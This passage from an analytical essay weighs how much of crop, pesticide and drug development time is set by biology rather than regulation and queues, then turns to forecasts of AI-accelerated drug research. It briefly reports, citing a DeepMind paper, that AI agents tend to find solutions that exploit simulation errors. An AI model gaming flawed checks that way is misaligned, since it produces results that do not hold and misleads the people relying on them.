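| Breeding and wide-area testing | Crosses the trait into commercial varieties and tests them in many places | 78.6 |
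| Regulatory science | Collects safety data | 112.2 |
| Registration and regulatory affairs | Applies for approvals and answers regulators' questions | 92.4 |
| Sum | | About 400 |

The last two stages add up to 204.6 months (17 years), which is 51.1% of the sum and longer than the whole project. *Introduction and scientific justification of data transportability for confined field testing* (Nakai, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) describes the 51.1% as a share of "nonconsecutive time", but most people who repeat the figure leave that out.

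The delay regulation causes depends on the critical path, which the surveys don't report. In Beghin and colleagues' reconstruction, safety studies begin about two and a half years into the project, breeding in year 6 and registration in the middle of year 8. If breeding takes 78.6 months, it ends in year 12 or 13. A company that needed no approvals might therefore launch four or five years sooner, which is 24 to 30% of the total. Phillips and Williams (2023) point out in *A Meta-Analysis of GM Crops Regulatory Approval Costs* that the earlier stages also produce some of the evidence regulators want, so the time saved could be larger.

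CropLife International, which represents pesticide and seed companies, commissioned both surveys, and the companies supplied the figures. The companies want lighter regulation, so they have a reason to stress how long approval takes. Outsiders can't easily check the figures because the companies keep their approval costs secret.

The surveys also cover an unusual group of traits, those in large commodity crops with approval for growing in two countries and for import in at least five. Ontario Grain Farmer's *Putting a price on plant biotechnology* (2012) gives averages of 11.7 years for canola and 16.3 for soybeans in the first survey, so a larger share of soybeans in the second could explain part of the increase. The number of companies also fell from six to four.

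Developers targeting one country can work faster and far more cheaply. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* cites an estimate of eight to nine years and $1.3 to $1.5 million for two non-profit institutions to develop a disease-resistant potato for farmers in a developing country, compared with the companies' average of $115 million in 2022.

### Field trials and paperwork

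Only part of the regulatory phase requires field trials. Developers grow the GM crop beside an ordinary variety at several sites to check, for example, that it hasn't become more likely to spread as a weed. The trials need a full growing season, but one may be enough. *Modernizing and harmonizing regulatory data requirements for genetically modified crops* (Storer, Simmons and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety file for an imaginary GM maize with a single season of trials at ten sites in the United States and Canada. A developer who wanted more data could add sites in the same season without lengthening the wait.

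Repeating the trials in other countries can take much longer. Nakai and colleagues report that African countries require about three years of local trials on average, compared with the usual one year elsewhere, even when good data already exist. Japan has required local trials for some crops it only imports, and China commissions its own trials. Japan began accepting foreign data for familiar traits in maize in 2014 and in cotton in 2019.

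Industry employees helped write both papers, which argue that regulators should ask for local trials only if they can name a plausible local harm. One comparison of 11 GM soybeans offers some support, because trials in Japan and the United States gave similar results. But the safety file for the imaginary maize assumes that no wild relatives grow in the country. That would be false in Mexico, where maize can cross with a wild grass called teosinte, so a Mexican regulator would have good reason to ask for more than trials in Iowa.

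Reviewing a safety file doesn't depend on the seasons. Beghin and colleagues found an average wait of 4.06 years for 11 GM crops that the European Union's food safety agency assessed for food and animal feed in 2022 and 2023. Permission to grow a crop in Europe would require closer scrutiny and more time.

In the United States, developers can voluntarily consult the FDA about the safety of a new GM food, and many buyers expect them to. According to BIO, the average consultation lengthened from 14.3 months in 2016 to 39.9 months in 2022. BIO accepts that the pandemic had strained the agency, but complains that the FDA was still putting some weedkiller-tolerant crops through the same full review as dozens of nearly identical ones. Growing seasons did not lengthen over those six years, so the extra 25.6 months were almost certainly due to institutional causes or limited capacity.

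Import approvals can delay a launch further. Grain from many farms mixes in trade, so a company that launches a crop before a major importer has approved it risks having whole shipments turned away. Even if the company applies to every major importer on the same day, it has to wait for the slowest one before launching.

Phillips and Williams report that first approvals in developing countries have taken two to seven years. They also estimate that in at least 40 maize-growing countries, a company would be unlikely to recover even the lowest probable cost of approval within ten years. Companies often don't apply in such countries, so farmers there may wait indefinitely. Surveys of completed projects will not include this delay.

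### Counting seasons

Suppose a Canadian company has a canola plant with a useful new gene, but in an old variety that yields poorly. It crosses the plant with a modern variety, then crosses the offspring with the modern variety again and again, each time keeping plants that have inherited the new gene. This is called backcrossing. After n backcrosses, the average share of the genome that comes from the modern variety is:

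Share = 1 − (1/2)^(n+1)

On average, plants from the first cross get 50% of their genome from the variety the breeder wants to improve. One backcross to that variety raises the share to 75%, and five raise it to 98.4%. These plants have only one copy of the new gene, so the breeder lets them pollinate themselves and keeps the quarter of the offspring that inherit two. One more generation produces enough seed for trials. The company then tests the new variety in Canada for two summers, so that one unusually wet or dry year doesn't distort the results.

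With one harvest a year, the work takes ten years. Many breeders save time by sending seed to the Southern Hemisphere to grow a second generation during the northern winter.

| Task | Generations or seasons | One harvest a year | Two harvests a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cross and five backcrosses | 6 | 6 years | 3 years |
| Two rounds of self-pollination | 2 | 2 years | 1 year |
| Field trials in Canada | 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
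| Total | 10 | 10 years | 6 years |

Growing the crop in Chile during the Canadian winter saves four years of breeding but can't replace the Canadian trials, because the company needs to know how the crop yields in Canada. Safety trials might not all have to take place there. If regulators accepted safety data from both hemispheres, the company could collect two seasons' worth in a year.

Safety trials needn't add any time if they run in the same summers as the yield trials. If another country requires three years of local trials, the total rises from six years to seven if the company starts them at the same time as its own, and to nine if it waits until its own have finished.

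Breeders can also reduce the number of generations by reading each seedling's DNA and picking the ones that inherited the most from the modern variety. They may then need only two or three backcrosses instead of five.

Seasons can also turn a short institutional delay into a long natural one. If a permit for a field trial arrives three weeks after the last sensible planting date, the trial has to wait until the following spring. Deciding a month sooner could save the company a year in that case, but moving a decision from November to October would save no time because planting would still have to wait for spring.

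### Gene-edited crops under two sets of rules

Gene editing changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place. Simple edits add no DNA from other species, and ordinary breeding could in principle produce the same result. Some countries therefore regulate edited crops like conventional ones, while others treat them as GM. Beghin and colleagues, whose work the USDA's foreign trade agency funded, compared the two approaches in three cases:

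| Case | Regulated like a conventional crop | Regulated as GM |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crop, from a survey of experts | 5 years, $10.5 million | 11 years, $20.5 million |
| Commodity crop from a large company | 10 years, $62 million | 15 years, $115 million |
| New wine grape variety in France | 19 years, $2.6 million | 23 years, $4.6 million |

In the first case, four of the six extra years come from approval, which the experts expected to take five years instead of one. The other two come from a slower launch, because processors and shoppers might be wary of a crop with a GM label. *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* gives a wider gap, with up to 14 years and $24.5 million under GM rules. Its cost under conventional rules is the same $10.5 million, so both sets of figures may come from the same survey.

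The second case is weaker evidence about regulation. Beghin and colleagues took the GM figures from the 2022 survey and assumed that lighter rules would cut each regulatory stage to 12 months and halve the time for breeding and testing. They justify the shorter breeding time partly by the precision of gene editing. But gene editing is just as precise when a regulator classifies the plant as GM, so some of the five-year saving comes from the technique and would remain under either set of rules.

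Delay also affects whether a crop is worth developing. At the 4% annual discount rate that Beghin and colleagues use, income that arrives five years later is worth 18% less today. They calculate that the large company would need $11 million a year to break even under the lighter rules and $31 million under GM rules. The gap is so wide because under GM rules the company also spends more, has fewer years of sales within the 30 years they consider, and farmers adopt its crop more slowly.

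Developers edited camelina, an oilseed, to produce more omega-3 oil. *A New Zealand Perspective on the Application and Regulation of Gene Editing* reports that the plant got through the USDA's process in two years. The full GM process would have taken an estimated six years or more and cost $30 to $50 million.

### European and American rules

In the European Union, a 2018 court ruling placed gene-edited plants under GM law. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed in December 2025 to treat plants with a limited number of small edits much like conventional ones. Under the agreement, the new rules apply two years after the law takes effect, so developers of edited crops in Europe still face the GM process in late 2026.

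In the United States, the USDA exempted certain single edits from its GM rules in 2020, but a federal court struck down the regulation in December 2024 and the older rules came back into force. Many edited plants, including the camelina, had escaped full regulation before 2020 too, so the change was less drastic than it sounds.

Under its 2020 rules, the USDA gave itself 180 days for the first review of plants that didn't qualify for an exemption, but BIO wrote in February 2023 that the department had not yet met this limit for any plant.

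*Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* lists China, Brazil, Japan, Australia, Thailand and India among the countries that have gone further by exempting the simplest edits from GM rules. But an exemption at home may save little time for an exported crop if a country that buys much of it still requires GM approval.

### Why some plants are slower than others

Outdoor farming is limited to two generations a year, but some plants can reproduce faster indoors. Wheat, barley and canola flower sooner when days are long. In a method called speed breeding, breeders grow them under lamps for about 22 hours a day and harvest the seed early. In 2018, researchers in Australia and Britain reported up to six generations a year of spring wheat, barley and chickpeas, and four of canola, compared with two or three in an ordinary glasshouse.

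At four generations a year, the eight breeding generations in the canola example would take two years instead of four, and the whole job would take four years instead of six. Even faster breeding could save at most another two years, because breeders would still need the two summers of trials. They can't tell from plants grown under lamps how much a field will yield in a dry summer.

Long days don't help every crop. Soybeans and rice flower when days are short, so breeders need a different lighting schedule for them. Winter wheat needs several weeks of cold before it flowers.

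Trees are much slower. An apple tree grown from seed often takes five years or more to flower because it first passes through a juvenile stage, when even extra light will not make it bloom. Researchers have shortened this stage in some fruit trees by adding a gene for early flowering and later breeding it out, but they still need to grow the final tree to maturity to learn how well it bears fruit.

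Grape growers can skip the seedling stage by planting cuttings, but a new vine needs several years to bear a useful crop. Beghin and colleagues describe how this affects a new French wine variety:

| Step | Conventional rules | GM rules |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work and growth in culture | 2 years | 2 years |
| Greenhouse | 3 years | 3 years |
| Field trial at one site | 6 years | 6 years |
| Field trials at several sites | 6 years | 6 years |
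| EU safety review | None | 4 years |
| Registration of the variety | 2 years | 2 years |
| Total | 19 years | 23 years |

In the first field trial, researchers wait three or four years after planting and then study the vines for two more. The second trial requires at least three years of normal harvests, plus time to graft the vines and let them grow. GM rules would raise the number of sites in the second trial from three to eight and its cost from $0.9 million to $2.4 million, but would not make it longer, because the vines at all eight sites grow at the same time. The EU review accounts for all four extra years. The four-year figure is based on other crops, since none of the 11 files that Beghin and colleagues examined was for a grape.

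Nature accounts for only part of the 12 years of field trials. A breeder could save up to six years by planting the single-site and multi-site trials at the same time, but would have to pay for the larger multi-site trial before knowing whether the vine had failed the single-site one. If the authorities accept the edited vine as a clone of an existing variety such as Merlot, the breeder can skip the multi-site trial and the registration tests. But the single-site trial then lasts 12 years, so the total falls only from 19 years to 17.

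### Pesticides

New pesticides take almost as long to develop as new crops, although they require no breeding. In a 2026 survey, also by AgbioInvestor for CropLife International, a new product took an average of 11.4 years and $307 million, according to Fertilizer Daily's *Crop protection R&D costs climb to $307M as regulatory burden lengthens development* (2026).

AgbioInvestor's *Time and Cost of New Agrochemical Product Discovery, Development and Registration* (2024) gives an average development time of 12.3 years for 2014 to 2019, one year longer than in the survey before. The latest average, 11.4 years, is almost a year shorter, which makes it about the same as two surveys earlier. Part of that time is natural, because companies need growing seasons to test whether a pesticide works and a standard cancer study in rats lasts two years. The averages don't show how large that part is.

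### Nature's share: a low and a high estimate

The low estimate for a GM crop uses the canola example with speed breeding. Eight generations indoors and two summers of trials take four years, or 24% of the 16.5-year average. This leaves out the time to grow the first modified plants from single cells, and a crop that reproduces more slowly than canola would take longer. However, reading the seedlings' DNA could save a few generations.

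The high estimate counts two whole stages from the 2022 survey as biological: selecting the best modified plant (35.3 months), and breeding and wide-area testing (78.6 months). Together they take 9.5 years, or 58% of the total. This is probably too high, because companies may spend part of those stages waiting for laboratory results, staff or decisions. In the canola example, with two harvests a year, breeding and field trials take only six years, or 36%.

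Natural delays would account for between 26% and 65% of a 23-year project to develop a GM grapevine. The lower figure counts only six years of field trials, which assumes the breeder planted both trials at once. The higher figure counts the trials in sequence and adds the three years in the greenhouse. Under conventional rules, the vine would need just as long in the vineyard, but the project would be four years shorter without the review, so natural delays would make up between 32% and 79% of it.

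## How the cases compare, and what institutional time buys

Across the seven cases, nature's share of the total time ranges from about 8% to about two-thirds.

| Case | Total time | Fixed by nature, given the evidence standard | Added by rules and organisation | Added by scarce capacity | Confidence in the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University laboratory project | 6 years, after 10 to 12 months' wait for a grant | 0.5 to 1.7 years (8–27%) | Up to 1.3 years for ethics approval and publication, plus most of the grant wait | 7 to 10 months for each failed grant application | Low: eight projects, recalled from memory |
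| Ordinary new drug | 10 years | 1 to 3.4 years (10–34%) | Up to 2.5 years of review and gaps between trials | Up to 4.1 years of enrolment | Moderate: good totals, rough division |
| Osteoporosis fracture trial | 3 to 4.4 years | 2 years (45–67%) | Little within the trial, but 12 years to change the standard | 1 to 2.4 years | Moderate: calculated with an assumed rate of recruitment |
| Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months | 145 days (42%) | About 18 days of final review | Part of the other 180 days | Fairly high: well-documented dates |
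| First human dose of a new drug in the United States | 26.5 months | At most 12 to 18 months of animal studies (45–68%) | About 7.5 months, judging by Australia | Not measured | Low: based on interviews |
| Alloy 617 | 18 years | 2.3 to 4.6 years (13–26%) | Up to 6.3 years of votes and endorsement | Not measured | Moderate: known test lengths, little record of idle time |
| Genetically modified crop | 16.5 years | 4 to 9.5 years (24–58%) | 4 to 5 years | Not measured | Low: figures from companies that want lighter rules |

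The three kinds of delay don't add up to the total, because some overlap and much of the remaining time is spent on work such as designing experiments and analysing data. Several entries are upper limits. For example, the drug row counts all enrolment time as scarce capacity, although narrow entry rules also slow enrolment.

The percentages depend heavily on the period measured. For example, the alloy's upper figure rises from 26% to 38% if only Idaho National Laboratory's 12-year project is counted. The fracture trial and the first human dose have the highest shares, and both are single stages that include a long biological wait. Over a whole ordinary project, nature accounts for about a third of the time at most, except in crops, where it may account for more than half.

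### What recurs and what differs

Removing one delay usually exposes another. When a company measures bone density instead of counting fractures, it can enrol its 500 women in about five weeks, and the wait for the 24-month scan then takes up 95% of the trial. Once canola breeders use speed breeding, the two summers of field trials make up half the total time. So when natural delays account for a large share of a timeline, the project may already have removed its other delays. Biological waiting took up a larger share of Moderna's eleven months than of an ordinary drug's ten years, even though it was less than half as long as the minimum biological wait for an ordinary drug.

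How long researchers must wait on nature depends largely on the standard of evidence. ASME's stricter limit on extrapolation for nuclear parts lengthened the creep tests that Alloy 617 needed by as much as 2.7 years. Osteoporosis researchers spent decades waiting for fractures to occur because the fluoride trial had discredited bone density as a substitute measure.

The fields differ in how much time extra money can save. A drug company can pay for more hospitals, which shortens enrolment as long as there are patients to find. An alloy laboratory can buy more test frames, but its longest test will take just as long. Plant breeders can add field sites, but they still have to wait for next summer, and a permit that arrives three weeks late can delay their work by a year.

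Mistakes are also harder to correct in some fields than in others. A regulator can take a drug off the market, but replacing a cracked part inside a reactor is much harder, and nobody can recall a gene that has spread into wild plants. Nuclear and crop regulators therefore have a better reason than drug regulators to ask for proof in advance, provided they can name the failure they are worried about.

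### Three kinds of institutional time

Whether institutional time is wasted depends on what it produces. Some of it produces information about whether a product works or is safe. Some produces trust or accountability, so that volunteers, buyers and the public can rely on a decision they didn't make. The rest is spent waiting in queues, which produces none of these.

| What the time produces | Steps from the cases |
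|---|---|
| Information | A second large trial of a drug; analysing phase 2 results before starting phase 3; the ASME votes, in which reviewers caught swapped stress figures; field trials of maize where it can cross with wild relatives |
| Trust or accountability | Ethics approval; NIH's checks for conflicts of interest; the nuclear regulator's endorsement of Alloy 617; the FDA's formal acceptance of bone density |
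| Neither | Waiting for the next grant deadline, or for a committee that meets every 45 days; a finished paper's wait in a journal's production queue; the 11 months by which the FDA overran its promised ruling on bone density |

Most steps combine useful work with work that adds little. Ethics committees in the European brain injury study asked useful questions, but the repeat reviews that some countries required may have added about three months without protecting anyone further. The nuclear regulator learned little by recalculating Alloy 617's stress limits, but its endorsement spares reactor designers from defending the creep data alone.

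Removing a queue also takes up people's time. A committee that meets weekly needs more of its members' time than one that meets every 45 days, and reviewers who can start on every application as soon as it arrives will sometimes have nothing to do.

The FDA's drug reviews are the best-studied mixed case. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. If the agency examined drugs as carefully as before, the 14 months it cut had been spent waiting in a queue. If it examined them less carefully, harmful drugs should have reached patients more often.

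### Review deadlines and later safety problems

The 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees also brought deadlines. The agency had to decide on 90% of priority drug applications within six months and 90% of the rest within 12 months, later shortened to 10. If it missed the target, it risked losing the fees that paid its reviewers.

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the result. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues then repeated the analysis over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012).

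The first check was whether the deadlines changed when the FDA made its decisions. Once the six-month deadline took effect, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in month six as in month four. Approvals did not bunch this way before the deadlines.

Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, the team then compared those approved in the last two months before the deadline with all the others. The team adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease.

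| Later event | Odds for drugs approved just before the deadline, relative to other drugs |
|---|---|
| New boxed warning, the FDA's strongest | 3.27 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 |
| Company stops selling a version of the drug | 1.54 (not statistically significant) |

With an odds ratio of 6.92, if 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn, about 12% of the deadline drugs would be. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the problems arise at the end of a review, when staff settle the label warnings and risk-management plans. Staff may give both too little attention when a deadline is near.

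FDA staff reached the opposite conclusion using the agency's own database. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) followed 219 drugs submitted from late 1997 onwards and found no link between the timing of a review and later boxed warnings or withdrawals. The staff thought reviewers probably couldn't have seen most of the later problems in the data they had, in which case more time would not have helped. The agency has an interest in that answer. Safety withdrawals are also so rare that both teams had few to study. There were only 11 among the 219 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result.

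A separate study in JAMA partly supports Carpenter. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 had a later safety event, and that events were more common after approvals close to the deadline. Yet drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, according to Pharmacy Times' *Drug Safety Concerns Often Noted After Receiving FDA Approval*, so a quick review isn't dangerous in itself. Straightforward applications may go through fast while doubtful ones take until the deadline, and doubtful drugs would have more safety events even without a deadline.

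Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, partly avoid this problem by comparing drugs approved in December with those approved in other months. Regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia approve far more drugs in December than in any other month, apparently to finish pending work before the year ends. December accounted for about 15% of American approvals, compared with the 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly. The December drugs were no more novel than others and hadn't spent unusually long under review, but they had significantly more reports of serious side effects, including deaths.

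Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. They add that this counts only the harm. If regulators are generally too strict, a hurried December approval may also save patients who would otherwise have waited, and the data on side effects can't be used to estimate how many.

These studies make it fairly likely that rushing the last weeks of a review does some harm. They don't show that the shorter reviews since 1992 have done more harm than good, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may bring a net benefit. The fees paid for more reviewers, which shortens the queue, but the deadlines also reduced the time reviewers have to think. A regulator could keep the extra reviewers and allow a few more weeks for difficult cases, or take a second look at drugs approved in the busiest periods, as Cohen and colleagues suggest.

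### Drugs approved before the proof was complete

Accelerated approval saves much more time than a review deadline does. The FDA uses this route most in cancer, where the surrogate endpoint is often the share of patients whose tumours shrink. Cancer drugs approved this way reach patients about three years sooner.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) traced all 166 cancer drug uses that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022.

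| Status in August 2024 | Number of uses | Share | Median time from accelerated approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval | 102 | 61% | 3.1 years |
| Withdrawn | 30 | 18% | 3.8 years |
| Still unresolved | 34 | 20% | Not applicable |

Full approval doesn't always mean that patients live longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirming trials showed a survival benefit. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. The FDA can grant full approval on another surrogate, such as the time until a tumour starts growing again.

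Ian Liu and colleagues looked more closely at 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017. *Fast-tracked cancer drugs often fail to prove benefit* (Axios, 2024) reports that after at least five years of follow-up, 63% had full approval but only 43% had been shown to improve survival or quality of life. Ten of the 46 were withdrawn, and seven still had no final decision after a median of 6.3 years (RAPS, 2024). Some of the unproven drugs may still work. A trial with no comparison group can't measure survival gains, and patients in a comparison group sometimes switch to the new drug, which hides its effect.

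How soon we learn whether a drug works depends partly on when the company starts the confirmatory trial. Tibau and colleagues found that full approval took a median of 2.8 years when that trial was already under way at accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Companies may start earlier with drugs they trust more, so the early start probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require an early start. Drugs that prolonged survival also reached full approval sooner, after 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 for other drugs, so a long wait after accelerated approval is a bad sign.

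*Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the old American procedure for withdrawing an approval as lengthy and tightly constrained by law. The 2022 law also streamlined that procedure. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 years for approvals in 2013 to 3.6 years for those in 2017. Part of that fall reflects shorter follow-up, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have spent 9.9 years on the market by 2024.

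Side effects also emerge late. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs, and the FDA later took safety action on 36 of them. Most of the actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. The figures can't show whether early approval was the cause, because there is no matching group of drugs with ordinary approval.

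*Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to count both the gains and the costs. It covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved early from 2012 to 2020, and the roughly 179,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance for older people, who took the drugs before the FDA made a final decision on those uses.

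Early access gave these patients an estimated 76,164 extra years of life, an average of about five months each. But three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, accounted for 68% of the gain. Nearly half the patients took drugs for uses with no survival benefit, and 17% took drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. Medicare spent an extra $20.1 billion, about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American analysts usually regard $100,000 to $150,000 as reasonable value for a year in good health.

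Naci and colleagues assume that drugs without survival data added nothing, which probably understates the gain somewhat. They also count only survival, so a drug that eased pain without prolonging life would show no benefit. Even so, the results make it hard to call accelerated approval as a whole either a success or a failure. Refusing every early approval would have deprived patients of tens of thousands of years of life, most of which came from a few very effective drugs.

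### How much proof is worth waiting for

A regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. By convention, trials are designed so that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of looking better than the comparison treatment. The same threshold applies to pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and to much milder conditions.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, instead looked for the trial that would minimise the expected loss of health. Their formula, slightly rearranged, is:

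Expected loss = ½ × c₁ × (αN + n) + ½ × c₂ × N × (β + γn)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for pancreatic cancer |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people with the disease | 22,670 |
| n | Participants in each of the trial's two groups | Depends on the trial |
| α | Chance of approving a useless drug | Depends on the trial |
| β | Chance of rejecting a drug that works | Depends on the trial |
| c₁ | Harm per patient from a useless drug's side effects, where 0 is none and 1 is death | 0.07 |
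| c₂ | Harm per patient from the disease, on the same scale | 0.71 |
| γ | Share of a good drug's benefit lost to delay for each participant added per group | 0.00004 |

One half of the formula covers a useless drug and the other a good one. Montazerhodjat and Lo assume the two are equally likely. A useless drug harms the people who take it in the trial and, if the regulator approves it, everyone who takes it afterwards. A good drug does no harm, but patients lose its benefit while the trial is running, and lose it altogether if the regulator rejects it.

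Putting a conventional trial and the best trial for pancreatic cancer into the formula gives:

| | Conventional trial | Trial with the lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Participants per group | 1,345 | 1,027 |
| Chance of approving a useless drug | 2.5% | 27.9% |
| Chance of rejecting a good drug | 10% | 1.2% |
| Expected loss from useless drugs | 67 | 257 |
| Expected loss from good drugs rejected | 805 | 100 |
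| Expected loss from good drugs delayed | 433 | 331 |
| Total, in equivalents of one death | 1,305 | 687 |

The looser threshold nearly halves the loss. Most of the improvement comes from rejecting fewer good drugs, and the smaller trial contributes only about 100 of the 617 units saved. Even for one of the deadliest cancers, the best trial needs three-quarters as many patients as the conventional one.

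For milder diseases, the same method calls for more proof. The best trial of a prostate cancer drug has 2,414 participants per group, 79% more than the conventional trial, and would normally take longer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives a best threshold of 23.9 to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

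The numbers depend on some generous assumptions. The formula counts the whole burden of the disease as the loss from rejecting a good drug, as if the drug would have cured everyone. If it relieved only a quarter of that burden, the expected losses would be nearly equal, at 376 for the conventional trial and 365 for the looser one. The result also depends on how many candidates work. The looser trial has the lower expected loss only if more than about 19% of them do. If only 10% did, the expected loss would be 368 for the conventional trial and 549 for the looser one.

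That condition may well hold for drugs that reach phase 3, since 58% of phase 3 trials succeed across all diseases. It would be much harder to meet for pancreatic cancer if few of the candidate drugs work. The case for a looser threshold in deadly diseases is therefore reasonable, but the 27.9% figure is too precise to take literally.

The FDA has published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods as the main support for a drug's approval. These methods combine a trial's results with earlier evidence, so they could take account of how promising a candidate was before its trial. Setting the approval threshold by the severity of the disease would be a further step.

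### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to weak evidence

People who want faster approval argue that delay kills more patients than bad drugs do, and that regulators rarely get the blame for it. Safety databases can include patients harmed by a new drug, but not those who die before a good drug arrives. Budish and colleagues' cancer study suggests that slow trials may also stop companies from developing a drug at all.

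Those who want stronger evidence reply that approving a drug can make it harder for researchers to learn more about it later. Once doctors can prescribe the drug, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it, and the company has less reason to finish the trial quickly. Patients may also pass over an older treatment that works better. In the hormone therapy trial, researchers found the treatment's net harm only after following thousands of women for years.

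Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different drugs. Early approval makes most sense when a disease kills quickly, existing treatments do little, and a confirming trial is already enrolling patients. It is much harder to justify for a pill that healthy people will take for decades, because a rare side effect can outweigh a small benefit and patients can usually wait without much harm.

Neither argument justifies time spent waiting in a queue. The evidence stayed the same while companies waited for the FDA's overdue ruling on bone density. Hiring more reviewers could shorten such waits without lowering the standard of evidence, but it would cost money.

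## How the split changes forecasts of AI-accelerated research

Amodei and Teslo both expect AI to design better drugs. They disagree about how soon patients would get them, because they make different assumptions about how long trials must take and how quickly institutions can change.

### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei imagines AI systems that are smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person and run in millions of copies. With their help, biologists would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

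Amodei claims that about one major discovery a year, such as CRISPR gene editing or genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, so he thinks talent limits the pace more than laboratory time does. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Since most discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

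Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in a single year, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. He calls this an "unavoidable constant delay". He attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to weak drugs. Because the average cancer drug extends survival by only a few months, researchers need a large trial to detect the benefit. If a drug that works really well took about a year, a decade would allow the "few tries" that Amodei thinks most problems need.

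In February 2026 Amodei discussed trials with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Teslo's article quotes Amodei as predicting that trials will take one year, but in the transcript Patel says "suppose it takes a year". Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than today, though not infinitely fast. This error hardly affects Teslo's argument, because the one-year figure is in Amodei's earlier essay.

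### Whether a better drug makes a trial faster

Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a drug's chance of success with the speed of its trial. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed. AI may raise that figure, but a sponsor confident in its drug still has to recruit and follow patients.

Teslo also doubts that AI will soon predict results well enough to make trials a formality. Developers train most of today's systems on data from cells and animals, which are a poor guide to what happens in people. Better predictions would require much more human data, which researchers can get only by running early trials, so slow trials delay improvements in the AI as well as new drugs.

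Teslo is right about confidence, but the size of a drug's effect does change how long a trial takes. In the osteoporosis example, a trial of a drug that halved the fracture rate needed about a quarter as many fractures as a trial of one that cut the rate by 30%.

The psoriasis pill zasocitinib is a good test of how much time a large effect saves. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026), 69 to 71% of patients in its two main trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13% on placebo. By the usual calculation, a trial with about ten patients in each group would have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. But the drug's phase 3 results come from nearly 3,000 patients, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). A company needs far more than 20 people to find uncommon side effects,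 and the drug's owner, Takeda, also compared it with a rival pill.

Researchers identified zasocitinib in 2020, and the FDA's decision on it is due in mid-March 2027. The drug will therefore have taken six or seven years to get from molecule to decision, which is quick by the industry's standards, although its main benefit can be measured in four months.

### Biology as the limit, and how fast institutions adapt

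Pearlman and others think the body will limit progress whatever institutions do. Teslo agrees that bodies need time to process a drug and develop side effects. Ageing is the extreme case, since a trial that counted deaths would have to follow many people for decades.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) explains why AI can't just avoid experiments. Old patient records can show that two things go together, but usually not that one causes the other. Simulations only approximate real processes, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit the errors. The paper proposes using both records and simulations to weed out weak ideas before the expensive tests.

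People who blame institutions for delays also disagree about how quickly those institutions will change. Amodei told Patel that regulators in rich countries have a hard time stopping a product that is clearly the best available and will make a lot of money. Teslo expects institutional reform to be the main obstacle to new surrogate endpoints, even if AI does the scientific work, and points to the 12 years it took to qualify bone density as one.

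So far, the evidence mostly favours Teslo. Companies have paid $100 million or more for a faster FDA review, so plenty of money was already at stake, yet development times still grew in 2025. The main evidence against Teslo's view is the pandemic, when regulators changed in weeks what they had left alone for years. Amodei's point about money is a stronger reason to expect that a drug will be approved than that it will be approved quickly, and he told Patel that approvals might come too slowly.

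### Adding institutions to the formula

The formula that Hebenstreit and colleagues used for laboratory projects divided all time except biological waiting by an acceleration factor. Giving institutions their own term makes the disagreement easier to see:

T = C/a + I/r + N

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| T | Total time | 120 months today |
| C | Cognitive work, such as planning trials, analysing data and writing applications | 20 months |
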